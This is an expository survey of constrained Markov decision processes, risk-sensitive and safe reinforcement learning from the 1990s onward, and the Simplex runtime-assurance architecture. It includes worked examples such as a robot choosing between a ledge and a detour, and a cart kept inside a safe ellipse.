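In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, as Szepesvári explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). With a cost limit, there may be no optimal deterministic policy, and the best policy may depend on the starting state. In the ledge example, the only deterministic policy within the limit is the detour, which earns 7, half a point less than the coin flip.

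A cost limit can make the optimal policy a random mixture of deterministic policies. The occupation measures of all policies form a convex solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner. The cost limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners on the edges between the old ones, where the policies are mixtures of the deterministic policies at each end.

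The number of constraint rows bounds how much the policy needs to randomize. At a corner of a linear program, there are no more positive variables than constraint rows. If the policy reaches n states and there are K cost limits, n + K rows are relevant, so at most n + K of the numbers x(s, a) are positive. Each reached state needs at least one positive number, for the action taken there, which leaves at most K extra. The policy therefore randomizes in at most K states. With a single limit, a robot in a building with 10,000 states needs to randomize in at most one of them.

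Beutler and Ross announced the single-constraint version in a note added in proof. Ross's *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) proved the general bound for long-run averages in the unichain case. Borkar's *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extended it to countably many states, and Feinberg and Shwartz's *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proved a matching bound for discounted problems.

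A safety engineer may not want a policy that chooses actions at random. McMahan's *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* lists predictability and trust among the reasons to prefer a deterministic policy. Ross showed that with one constraint, a fixed rotation can replace the random choice, so a robot that crosses every day could alternate between the ledge and the detour. Either way, on days when the robot takes the ledge, its chance of a fall is still 0.02, which is twice the limit.

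Adjusting the reward is also not enough to produce the required randomization. With a penalty of 49 for falling, a learner always takes the ledge, and with 51 it always takes the detour. At 50 the two routes are equally good, so the reward doesn't favor taking each half the time over any other mix. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example of a constrained problem whose optimal policy no weighted sum of the rewards can induce, and adds the multiplier to the state so that the policy can respond to it.

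### Long queues and Altman's book

A queue with an unlimited buffer has infinitely many states, and state-action frequencies can then give the wrong average cost. *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) gives a counterexample in which the system moves from state n to state n + 1 at every step and incurs a cost of 1 each time. Its long-run share of time in any given state is zero, so the average cost computed from the frequencies is zero, while the true average is 1. Altman and Shwartz found conditions that keep probability from escaping to infinity in this way. Under those conditions, the geometry of the finite case still holds, including the deterministic corners and the linear program.

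They applied the theory to a server shared by several classes of customers, with limits on weighted sums of the average queue lengths. Each strict priority policy is an ordering of the classes, so four classes give 24 policies. A small linear program finds the share of time to give each ordering, and the server switches orderings only when the system returns to a chosen state.

Altman and Shwartz also noticed that the long-run average cost depends only on the proportions in which the controller eventually uses each action in each state. A controller that does not know the arrival rates can therefore estimate them while it runs and still achieve the same average as one that knew them from the start. This suits a network operator, but it is a problem for a robot, because falls during a learning period of finite length don't count toward a limit on the long-run average, however many there are.

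Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, published in 1999, put this material into one framework and became the standard reference. It covers finite models, then infinite ones, with occupation measures, linear programs, Lagrangians and bounds on randomization for each type of cost. Its worked application is the control of flow and service in a single-server queue.

This theory was hard to apply to a learning robot. The linear program requires the transition probabilities, which a learner does not have. It also requires a variable for every state-action pair, and a robot described by ten quantities with a hundred levels each has 10²⁰ states.

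### Learning the price

Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, removed the need to know the transition probabilities. In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic estimates how good each state is under the current policy, and the actor shifts the policy towards actions that turn out better than the critic estimated. The critic has to learn faster than the actor so that its estimates keep up with the changing policy. Borkar added a multiplier that is updated more slowly than either.

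Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic*, write out the updates for a later algorithm of the same kind. In terms of rewards, with one limit d on the average cost per step and one stored value V(s) per state, each step begins by computing a surprise

δ = r − λ(c − d) − ρ + V(s′) − V(s),

where ρ is a running average of the priced reward r − λ(c − d). The algorithm then makes four changes, in which θ stands for the parameters of the policy and U for a running average of the cost:

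- V(s) increases by αₙ δ,
- θ increases by βₙ δ ∇ log π(a | s),
- U increases by αₙ (c − U),
- λ increases by κₙ (U − d), and the algorithm then cuts it off at zero and at some large maximum.

All three step sizes shrink over time, but βₙ shrinks faster than αₙ, and κₙ faster still. For example, αₙ can be n^(−0.6), βₙ n^(−0.8) and κₙ 1/n. The actor's step has a plus sign in Panda and Bhatnagar's pseudocode, as it does above, but their algorithm minimizes costs, so an implementation should subtract the step.

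The multiplier changes so slowly that the actor and critic have time to find a good policy for its current value. Each multiplier update can therefore treat the policy as nearly optimal for the current λ and move downhill on g(λ). The envelope theorem of mathematical economics gives the slope. When λ changes a little, the best policy changes too, but this has no first-order effect on the maximum. The slope of g is then just d − C(π) for the current best policy π, and the learner can estimate it from the costs it observes. Beutler and Ross had proved essentially the same fact for their multiplier, and the slow update automates their search for its value.

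Borkar's algorithm kept a separate entry for each state, so the second obstacle remained. *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation for discounted cost constrained Markov decision processes* (Bhatnagar, 2010) replaced the table with an approximation that has far fewer parameters, and allowed several constraints at once. The method decides how to change the policy by randomly perturbing all the policy's parameters together and observing the effect, so the number of simulations per update does not grow with the number of parameters. In 2012, Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan did the same for long-run averages, using a policy-gradient actor like the one above, and tested the method on a multistage routing problem.

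With approximation, Bhatnagar proved convergence only to a locally optimal policy. The duality gap may also no longer be zero, because that result relies on every mixture of frequencies being available, and a restricted family of policies may leave some out. In the ledge example, the gap is 0.5 when the family contains only the two deterministic policies.

The early proofs also gave no rate of convergence. Panda and Bhatnagar derived one for the long-run average case. The number of samples needed grows roughly as ε^(−2.5), where ε bounds the squared gradient of the Lagrangian, so making ε ten times smaller takes about 316 times as much data. This rate matches the earlier one for unconstrained actor-critic learning, so the slowly updated multiplier does not worsen the bound.

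The papers of 2005 and 2010 both appeared in *Systems & Control Letters*. Borkar had worked on the theory of constrained chains for years before turning it into a learning algorithm, so this was more control theorists extending their own theory than machine learning borrowing from operations research. Many later methods with neural networks also used a Lagrange multiplier that rises and falls during learning.

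### What a limit on expected cost leaves open

A limit on an expectation applies to the average over runs, so a policy can take more risk in some runs if it takes less in others. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot either to a site with a detour and a ledge, where the chance of a fall is 0.02, or to a site with no hazard, and the limit on the probability of a fall is still 0.01. The best plan now takes the ledge whenever there is one, because 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. But a robot that started at the ledge site with the same limit would take the ledge only half the time, so the owner would no longer choose the original plan once the coin had sent the robot there. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that in problems with several permanent destinations the only optimal policy may break Bellman's principle of optimality in this way, and that constraints on each run avoid the problem.

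Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.9, a robot that incurs no cost for its first 44 steps and one unit at every step after that has a total discounted cost of only 0.097. It satisfies a limit of 0.1, although its long-run average cost is as high as it could be.

Neither the limit nor the convergence proofs cover costs during learning. Suppose the robot on the ledge survives its falls, λ starts at 0, and each crossing adds the observed cost minus 0.01 to λ. While the robot keeps taking the ledge, λ rises by 0.01 per crossing on average, so it needs about 5,000 crossings to reach 50, and in that time the robot falls about 100 times. A step size a hundred times larger would cut this to about one fall, but then a single fall would raise λ by 99, and the robot would overreact to chance. Even when λ is near the right value, the policy tends to swing between the two routes. Ding, Wei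 and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, connect such oscillation with broken constraints and sensitivity to settings, and design methods whose final policy converges, so the user does not have to rely on an average over many policies.

More recent work measures the violations that accumulate during learning. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, give an efficient algorithm for finite problems in which both the accumulated violation and the shortfall in reward grow roughly as √T after T steps. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm that has to control both can improve on this rate. Over a million steps, the total violation is on the order of a thousand units, times a constant that depends on the problem, and it keeps growing even as the average per step goes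 to zero. Steps below the cost limit also cancel earlier violations in this total, so a robot that falls early and is very careful afterwards can end with a violation of zero.

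## Risk in early reinforcement learning, 1994 to 2012

Reinforcement learning researchers began studying risk about ten years before Borkar's constrained actor-critic algorithm, and at first made little use of constrained MDP theory. In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Heger (1994) remarked that most of them had ignored risk, although decision theory offered many alternatives to expected return. Heger chose a very cautious one, which judges a policy only by the worst return it can produce.

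### Remembering the worst

After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves the stored value Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Heger's version, Q̂-learning, keeps the lower of the two numbers instead:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) ).

A value can only decrease, so it has to start high. The learner needs neither probabilities nor a step size. In the ledge example, the value of crossing drops to 10 after the first safe crossing and stays there until the robot first falls, which takes 50 crossings on average. The value then drops permanently to −90, and the robot takes the detour.

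García and Fernández reproduce Heger's example, which has three states and two policies. The first policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst return of 44 + 2γ, while the second has an expected and worst return of 310 + 2γ. A learner that maximizes expected return chooses the first policy, gaining one point on average but risking a return 266 points lower than the second policy's.

Caution sacrifices little reward in that example, but it usually sacrifices more. The worst case of the ledge is −90 whether the chance of a fall is 0.02 or one in a billion. In 2003 Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in a simulated world with a cliff and some randomness, where the learner always took the action that looked best. According to García and Fernández, Gaskett found that the extreme pessimism of Q̂-learning could do more harm than good. A likely reason is that when every route has some chance of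 ending over the cliff, all routes have the same worst case, so the learner's estimates don't favor heading for the goal.

Gaskett proposed a compromise that moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ[(1 − β) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + β minₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

With β = 0, the method is ordinary Q-learning. With β = 0.5, it was about as pessimistic as Heger's method, though the learner reached the goal in some cases. The method takes the minimum over the learner's own next actions, not over chance outcomes, so β mainly guards against bad choices later on. On the ledge, where the run ends after one choice, β makes no difference.

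Heger also proposed a softer criterion, which ignores the worst returns as long as their total probability is below some α. With α = 0.01, the ledge is still worth −90. With α = 0.05, the criterion ignores the fall and values the ledge at 10, more than its average of 8. A robot using this criterion would then value the ledge more than a risk-neutral robot does, even though the criterion is meant to make it cautious.

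### Weighting surprises by their sign

Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a criterion between the average and the worst case. They left the rewards and states alone and changed how strongly the learner reacts to a surprise. In Q-learning the surprise is

d = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and their rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(1 − κ sign(d)) d,

where α is now the step size and κ lies between −1 and 1. At κ = 0.5, a disappointment moves the value three times as far as an equally large pleasant surprise.

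The value q of the ledge settles where the weighted surprises cancel:

0.98(1 − κ)(10 − q) = 0.02(1 + κ)(q + 90).

This gives q = 8 at κ = 0, 6.35 at κ = 0.3 and 4.23 at κ = 0.5, and q approaches −90 as κ approaches 1. The robot switches to the detour at κ ≈ 0.205.

Neuneier and Mihatsch proved that for any κ strictly between −1 and 1, the values have a unique solution, and that a learner with a table of values converges to it with probability one. Convergence slows as κ approaches −1 or 1.

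They tested the method on an artificial stock whose price tended to rise but became more likely to crash the higher it went. The learner could hold stock or cash and paid a fee to move into stock. At κ = 0.3 it became more reluctant to buy, at 0.8 it also became more cautious about stock it already held, and at 0.9 it chose stock in only five of the possible situations. The worst-case policy never invested, because the price could always fall. From a risky starting point, 10,000 simulated runs each at κ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4 showed fewer losses than at κ = 0, and the gains did not differ significantly. A penalty on variance would have discouraged large gains as well as large losses.

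A designer still has to choose κ, and it is hard to do so from a safety requirement. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, note that there is no explicit formula for how the parameter affects the value function. The one-step ledge has such a formula, but in a longer task a designer cannot tell directly which κ keeps the chance of a fall below 1 percent.

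### The exponential criterion without a model

Neuneier and Mihatsch rejected the kind of criterion Howard and Matheson used because it led to time-dependent policies and had no model-free algorithm.

The logarithm causes the second difficulty. Q-learning works because averaging many single samples gives the value it is meant to estimate. But for a single crossing, −(1/θ) log exp(−θR) is just R, so a learner that applies this formula to each crossing and averages the results gets 8 for the ledge instead of the correct 6.62 at θ = 0.01.

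In 2002 Borkar published a Q-learning algorithm that avoids both problems. It optimizes long-run growth without discounting, so the policy need not change with time, and it stores the exponential quantity itself and leaves the logarithm until the end. In terms of rewards, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ exp(−θr) minₐ′ Q(s′, a′) / Q(s₀, a₀) − Q(s, a) ],

where (s₀, a₀) is any fixed state-action pair. This is Howard and Matheson's multiplicative recursion with observed transitions in place of known probabilities. The division stops the numbers from growing or shrinking without limit, and Q(s₀, a₀) converges to the eigenvalue λ of the best policy. If the robot returns to the start after every crossing and the detour serves as the fixed pair, the values at θ = 0.01 settle at 0.936 for the ledge and 0.932 for the detour. Smaller is better here. Taking −(1/θ) log of each gives the familiar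 6.62 and 7.

In the longer journal version of their work, also published in 2002, Neuneier and Mihatsch still argued against the exponential criterion, partly because it had no obvious model-free algorithm. Few researchers followed up on Borkar's work, and in *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017) listed only his 2001 and 2002 papers under exponential utility in reinforcement learning. They also noted that most risk-sensitive work assumed a known model.

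### Learning the probability of an error

Geibel and Wysotzki objected to treating risk as a property of the return. In a chemical plant, the return is the yield, and they thought it inappropriate to measure explosions on the same scale, particularly when people could die. A large penalty for explosions would make them rarer, but the designer would not know how rare.

They instead marked certain states as error states, which end the run, and defined the risk of a state as the probability of reaching an error state from it. The learner receives a separate signal of 1 when a run ends in error and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected sum of this signal equals the risk, so the learner can estimate the risk in a second table with the same method it uses to estimate the return.

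The aim is to maximize the value V while keeping the risk ρ below a limit ω. For a fixed weight ξ, the learner maximizes ξV − ρ. It starts at ξ = 0, which gives the policy with the lowest risk and shows whether the limit is achievable. It then raises ξ until the risk exceeds ω. Apart from scale, this is Beutler and Ross's penalized problem with λ = 1/ξ, so raising ξ from 0 is equivalent to lowering λ from infinity. In the ledge example, the preferred route changes at ξ = 0.02, which corresponds to the λ = 50 found earlier. With ω = 0.01, the learner keeps to the detour because it searches only deterministic policies. Geibel and Wysotzki accepted the lower return because they wanted efficient learning and predictable behavior.

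Their method is a heuristic, and it can oscillate when the return is discounted but the risk is not. Discounting both prevents the oscillation but understates the risk, as discounting does with any cost limit.

In a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges, each move had a 21 percent chance of going in an unintended direction. The risk limit ω was 0.13. The policy that maximized expected return averaged 0.46, compared with 0.442 for the lowest-risk policy, but it exceeded the limit in two starting states where the lowest-risk policy did not. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with an intermediate policy that exceeded the limit in no more states than the lowest-risk policy.

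The larger experiment concerned a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller had to keep the outflow close to 0.8 for 16 steps while random inflows pushed the tank level towards its limits of 0.25 and 0.75. Li and colleagues had solved this problem in 2002 using a known linear model and Gaussian inflows, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki's learner needed only samples. The numbers below are squared deviations from the target outflow, so lower is better.

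| Controller | 20% chance of violation allowed | 10% chance allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The controller in the last row could observe the tank level, which Li and colleagues' controller could not, so its better result is not directly comparable with theirs. When both methods fixed the outflows in advance, the learned controller did better than Li and colleagues' at the looser limit and worse at the stricter one. In a harder version of the task that also limited chemical concentrations, the learner's lowest risk was 6.2 percent, so it could not have met a 5 percent limit.

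Geibel and Wysotzki also ran Neuneier and Mihatsch's method on the tank. It set the outflow to 0.8 at every step, whatever the value of κ. The reward depended only on the outflow, so this policy had a perfect return with no variance, even when the tank overflowed. No method based only on the return could have done better with that reward.

García and Fernández object that a learner that estimates the probability of an error must visit error states, such as helicopter crashes or bankruptcies, repeatedly before it can avoid them. To estimate the 0.02 chance of a fall with a standard error of 0.005, the robot needs about 784 crossings and will fall about 16 times. Falls in a simulator are harmless, but someone has to build a simulator that models them accurately.

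### Exploring with outside knowledge

García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments a learner cannot completely avoid undesirable states without external knowledge. That knowledge can be as simple as a good starting point. The winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition used an evolutionary method whose initial population included neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies. However, a learner that starts well can still reach undesirable states when it later tries to improve.

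In 2008, Hans and colleagues combined a backup policy, which brings the system from a critical state back to a safe one, with a safety function that grades how safe each state is. The learner can try unfamiliar actions as long as the backup policy can still return the system to a safe state. The method depends on the safety function identifying critical states in time. Hans and colleagues tested it on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine.

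García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, started with a controller that was robust but not very good. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, stores situations the controller has handled and tries small changes to the controller's actions in similar ones. If the current state is unlike anything stored, the original controller takes over. PI-SRL uses unfamiliarity as the sign of danger, so it does not need a record of crashes. They tested it on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and the management of a simulated business. A small change in a familiar state can still cause damage, which they aimed to avoid "or at least minimize".

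Moldovan and Abbeel required exploration policies under which the learner can probably get back to its start. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in general. They used linear programming to search a smaller set of policies that all meet the condition, and applied the method to exploration of Martian terrain. The guarantee depends on the learner's prior beliefs about the dynamics, because the learner has to judge before making the trip whether it can get back.

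### What they took from control and operations research

Neuneier and Mihatsch's 1998 paper discusses exponential utility but cites neither Howard and Matheson nor any work on constrained MDPs. The 2002 version adds citations to Howard and Matheson and to a book on H-infinity control, but still cites nothing on constraints.

Geibel and Wysotzki knew the constrained theory much better, citing Altman's book and several papers by Feinberg and Shwartz. They explain that they could not use these methods because the methods needed a known model and did not extend to continuous states like the level of a tank. They do not cite Beutler and Ross, although their search over ξ serves much the same purpose. Borkar's constrained actor-critic algorithm came out in the same year. It relied on a table of states, so it would not have solved the tank problem without changes, but it had a convergence theory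 for adjusting the weight on the constraint, which Geibel and Wysotzki's heuristic lacked.

Constrained reinforcement learning was in practical use for tax collection by 2010, when Abe and colleagues reported on a system deployed at the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance. The constraints came from the law, business rules and available resources. García and Fernández note that Abe and colleagues treated these constraints as fixed and known at each learning iteration, whereas most other constrained methods define them over a whole run. The department could state its limits in advance, which made the problem simpler than having to learn what makes a helicopter crash.

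### Borkar's algorithm in 2026

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) applies the 2002 algorithm to a hard constraint. It splits control between a regular controller, which minimizes average cost, and an emergency controller, which is meant to keep the system in a safe set forever. The probability of staying safe for n steps shrinks roughly like exp(λn), where λ is at most zero. The emergency controller maximizes λ. If the chance of staying safe is 0.999 at every step, λ is about −0.001.

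That probability is a product over steps, like the exponential of a sum of rewards, so Borkar's update applies almost unchanged. The factor exp(−θr) becomes 1 if the next state is safe and 0 otherwise. The minimum over next actions becomes the value of the best emergency action against the worst regular one, so the emergency controller does not depend on the regular controller choosing safe actions.

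Lin and colleagues tested the method in a small grid and in a car task simplified to 169 safe states, with 100 random seeds each. The final policies had no chance of entering an unsafe state within 60 decisions, while policies from two competing methods with the same actions often had some chance of doing so. The result depends on one of those actions, Shield, which by construction never enters an unsafe state. The emergency controller only had to learn to choose it. The guarantee applies only to the policy that learning converges to, with exploration switched off. During training the learner can still enter unsafe states, after which the run restarts.

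## The Simplex architecture and runtime assurance, from the 1990s

Lin and colleagues' emergency controller has to be trained. In the 1990s, software engineers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote such a controller by hand, verified it, and let it override any other program. They called this design the Simplex architecture. They wanted to install new control software in plants that had to keep running, a problem unrelated to learning.

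### Upgrading a running plant

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved a manufacturing process and demonstrated the improvement on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted it because the change, though small, meant editing several hundred lines of control code whose author had left, and the last attempt to edit that code had shut down the whole process.

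The standard protection against failure was to run the same program on several computers and take a majority vote. This protects against a broken computer but not against a bug, because every copy of the program contains the same bugs. Voting also makes upgrades difficult. If a minority of the copies are new, the old ones outvote them, however good the new version is. If the majority are new and contain a bug, the system fails.

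Sha and colleagues therefore let two controllers issue different commands, as long as both keep the plant within the same safety limits. They compare this to an airliner's oxygen masks, which differ from a pressurized cabin but also keep the passengers alive.

Simplex has three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the plant, and it can be new, complicated and contain many bugs. A simple, trusted controller only has to keep the plant safe. Switching logic monitors the plant and gives control to the trusted controller before the plant leaves that controller's recoverable region, the set of states from which the controller can still prevent harm.

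An untrusted program can also fail by hanging or by using up the processor's time. The trusted part therefore handles all communication with the plant and can have priority on the processor. A new program first runs alongside the old one on live data, while the system monitors its output without using it. The new program takes over only once its output has settled.

In a demonstration, the team used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the controller while it ran, adding any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but never degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, then applied Simplex to plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. This was closer to the original problem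 of upgrading controls without stopping the system.

### The largest safe ellipsoid

The switching logic requires a description of the recoverable region, or at least of a part of it that it can check quickly. In a 1999 study of the inverted pendulum, Seto and Sha approximated the region by an ellipsoid.

Near the target, a linear model describes the plant as ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is the state measured from the target, ẋ is its rate of change and u is the command. If the trusted controller uses u = Kx, then ẋ = Fx with F = A + BK. The operating limits have the form aᵢᵀx ≤ 1, as in *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018). For example, keeping a pendulum within 0.3 radians of vertical takes two such limits, one for each side.

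The designer seeks the largest ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 that respects every limit and that the state never leaves under the trusted controller. Under this controller, xᵀPx changes at the rate xᵀ(FᵀP + PF)x. If the matrix in brackets is negative definite, this rate is negative everywhere except at the target, so xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function and the state cannot leave the ellipsoid. The largest value of aᵢᵀx inside the ellipsoid is the square root of aᵢᵀP⁻¹aᵢ, so each limit requires aᵢᵀP⁻¹aᵢ ≤ 1.

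The volume of the ellipsoid grows with the determinant of P⁻¹. Writing Q for P⁻¹ turns the search into

maximize log det Q subject to FQ + QFᵀ ≺ 0, aᵢᵀQaᵢ ≤ 1 for every i, and Q ≻ 0,

where ≺ 0 and ≻ 0 mean negative and positive definite. These constraints are linear matrix inequalities: each requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive or negative definite. The problem is convex, so standard solvers find the global optimum. They can also choose the controller at the same time. Replacing KQ with a new unknown Y turns FQ into AQ + BY, which is again linear, and K is then YQ⁻¹.

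Consider a cart on a track, p meters from its target and moving at velocity v. It must stay within 1 meter of the target and below 1 meter per second, and its motor can accelerate it by at most 1 meter per second squared. The trusted controller sets the acceleration to −p − v. The largest ellipse is then

(4/3)(p² + pv + v²) ≤ 1.

This ellipse just touches all the limits. Under the trusted controller, the left side shrinks at a rate equal to its own value, so it decays exponentially.

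Suppose the cart is at p = 0.5 with v = 0.4, where the left side is 0.81. The high-performance controller proposes full acceleration away from the target for the next 0.1 seconds. The switching logic predicts that this would lead to p = 0.545 and v = 0.5, where the left side is 1.09, so it rejects the command. The trusted controller brakes at 0.9 instead, and the left side falls to 0.73. The logic has to predict the next state because the guarantee no longer applies once the cart is outside the ellipse.

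Ellipsoids of this kind predate Simplex, and engineers still use them. *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (2025) cites early work by Usoro and Šiljak on ellipsoids that tolerate the largest disturbances. It uses linear matrix inequalities to design safety filters, which check a proposed action and replace it if it is unsafe.

The calculation is valid only for the model it starts from. Wang and colleagues point out that damage to the wheels of a pendulum's cart raises the friction, so the old ellipsoid may no longer be safe. Their version of Simplex adds a monitor that estimates how far the plant has departed from the model and switches controllers when the estimate passes a threshold. This version still requires known bounds on the change, as well as working sensors and actuators.

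### Simplicity, sorting and the Boeing 777

In 2001 Sha turned the design into a general principle in the article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which questioned the common belief that diverse software is automatically robust. A later position paper by Sha, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can let the fast program rearrange the list, without letting it add, delete or alter items, and then check in a single pass whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

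Control is harder because it may be impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct. In Sha's approach, the system only has to check whether the trusted controller could still handle the resulting state. If the command might lead to instability, the system rejects it, and otherwise gives it "the benefit of doubt".

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had by then been in use for over 25 years. Sha calls the older laws simple because they are mature and well understood. According to Sha, the 777 under its normal controller "should fly within the stability envelope of its secondary controller."

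This is Sha's interpretation of the aircraft, offered as an example of the principle rather than an application of Simplex. In this statement, Sha describes how the aircraft should fly but does not say that switching logic enforces the envelope.

Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, found that developers had trouble using Simplex because it was unclear which problems it solved. Crenshaw applied it to the vision system of a laboratory test bed where model cars had been colliding, so the untrusted component was a source of measurements rather than a controller. Afterwards the system reported the cars' locations correctly at least 99 percent of the time, and the cars stopped when their locations were uncertain.

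### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation had a similar problem with certification. Sha describes a flight control system that as a whole must meet Level A, the highest software safety level. Its autopilot meets that level, but takes commands from a guidance system too complex to rise above Level C. In a 2000 study, Seto, Ferreira and Marz used linear matrix inequalities to design a trusted controller for landing an F-16 automatically. Engineers increasingly used the term runtime assurance for the general approach of monitoring an untrusted controller in operation and switching to a trusted backup before safety is lost.

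Early versions of Simplex depended on the operating system and the processor, so the verified controller could not run if the operating system crashed. In 2009 Bak and colleagues addressed this with the system-level Simplex architecture, which puts the trusted controller and the switching logic on separate hardware.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance applies the same idea with the pilot as the untrusted controller. The US Air Force began fielding such a system on the F-16 in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It must wait until almost the last moment because pilots who fly low on purpose would not accept a system that kept interrupting them.

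In 2017, the standards organization ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for bounding the behavior of unmanned aircraft with complex functions. A 2021 revision broadened it to aircraft systems generally and put "run-time assurance" in the title. Like Simplex, it uses a monitor that can switch from a complex function to a recovery function. The developer still has to work out when a particular aircraft must switch.

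### Neural Simplex

In the original Simplex, once the trusted controller took over, it stayed in charge until someone re-enabled the controller it had replaced. That is reasonable for a faulty upgrade that an engineer will repair. But a robot whose learned controller makes one mistake would have to finish its mission, if it could, with a controller designed only for safety.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the neural network while the trusted controller is in charge, then returns control to the network automatically. During retraining, the network keeps proposing actions, which are simulated for one time step but not carried out. The results are added to the training data, with a large penalty for any action that would have left the recoverable region, so the network can learn from its mistakes safely.

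Their main test was a small rover crossing a field of obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 meters per second and it brakes at 1.6 meters per second squared, so it needs up to 0.2 meters to stop. It must stop at least 0.2 meters from any obstacle, plus another centimeter to allow for gaps between its sensors. At full speed, the trusted controller must therefore take over before the nearest reading drops below 0.41 meters. It returns control only at 0.81 meters. The extra 0.4 meters, which the rover covers in five time steps at full speed, prevents constant switching between the two controllers.

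The trusted controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in control for about 71,000 time steps in total. Each of those steps produced one retraining update. Phan and colleagues then tested the original and retrained networks without the trusted controller, using the same 1,000 starting points for both.

| Outcome in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
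|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Dangerous proposals fell steadily, although more runs timed out for a while. The 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, presumably because they concentrated on the situations where the network had been failing. The obstacles stayed in the same places, so the table does not show how well the improvement carries over to a new field.

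A second experiment, on an inverted pendulum, compared two ways of training a network from scratch. In the first, the trusted controller replaced each unrecoverable action, and the network learned from the replacement. In the second, the network learned from its own action with a penalty, and the trusted controller then ended the run safely. When tested without the trusted controller as a backup, the first kind of network proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. The second kind never did so in 500 steps. Replacing bad actions kept the pendulum safe during training but did not teach the network to avoid them. This result also matters for shields, the safety filters that formal methods researchers were developing at the time.

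Phan and colleagues also tested an artificial pancreas, where the trusted controller can only switch off the insulin pump, because the pump cannot remove excess insulin from the body. They deliberately undertrained the network. It triggered a switch to the trusted controller in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

### The cost of a small trusted region

The rejected command in the cart example was harmless, because the cart could still have braked at full strength afterward and stopped 0.67 meters from the target, well inside the limit. The trusted controller's ellipse contains only about three quarters of the states from which some braking maneuver could keep the cart within all its limits, so the switching logic intervenes unnecessarily in the rest.

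Ellipsoids fill less of the allowed region as the number of variables grows. If the only limits are separate bounds on each variable, the largest ellipsoid fills 79 percent of the region with two variables, 31 percent with four and about 0.25 percent with ten. An untrusted controller confined to such a small ellipsoid will keep running into its boundary.

One remedy is to calculate more while the system runs. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combines a region verified in advance with an online calculation of the states the system can reach. In the cart example, an online check would show that one 0.1-second step of full braking returns the cart from the predicted state to the ellipse without breaking a limit, so the switching logic could have allowed the command. On an inverted pendulum with limited motor force, the combined method more than doubled the region the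 designers could verify. It also ran on small embedded processors.

In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) object that many papers on Simplex assume a verified trusted controller and correct switching logic, and so leave out the hard part. Their system is able to expand, during use, the region of states that the trusted controller is known to handle. When the high-performance controller is about to leave this region, the system tries to prove that the trusted controller could handle the new states too. If the proof succeeds, the system adds those states permanently and does not intervene there again.

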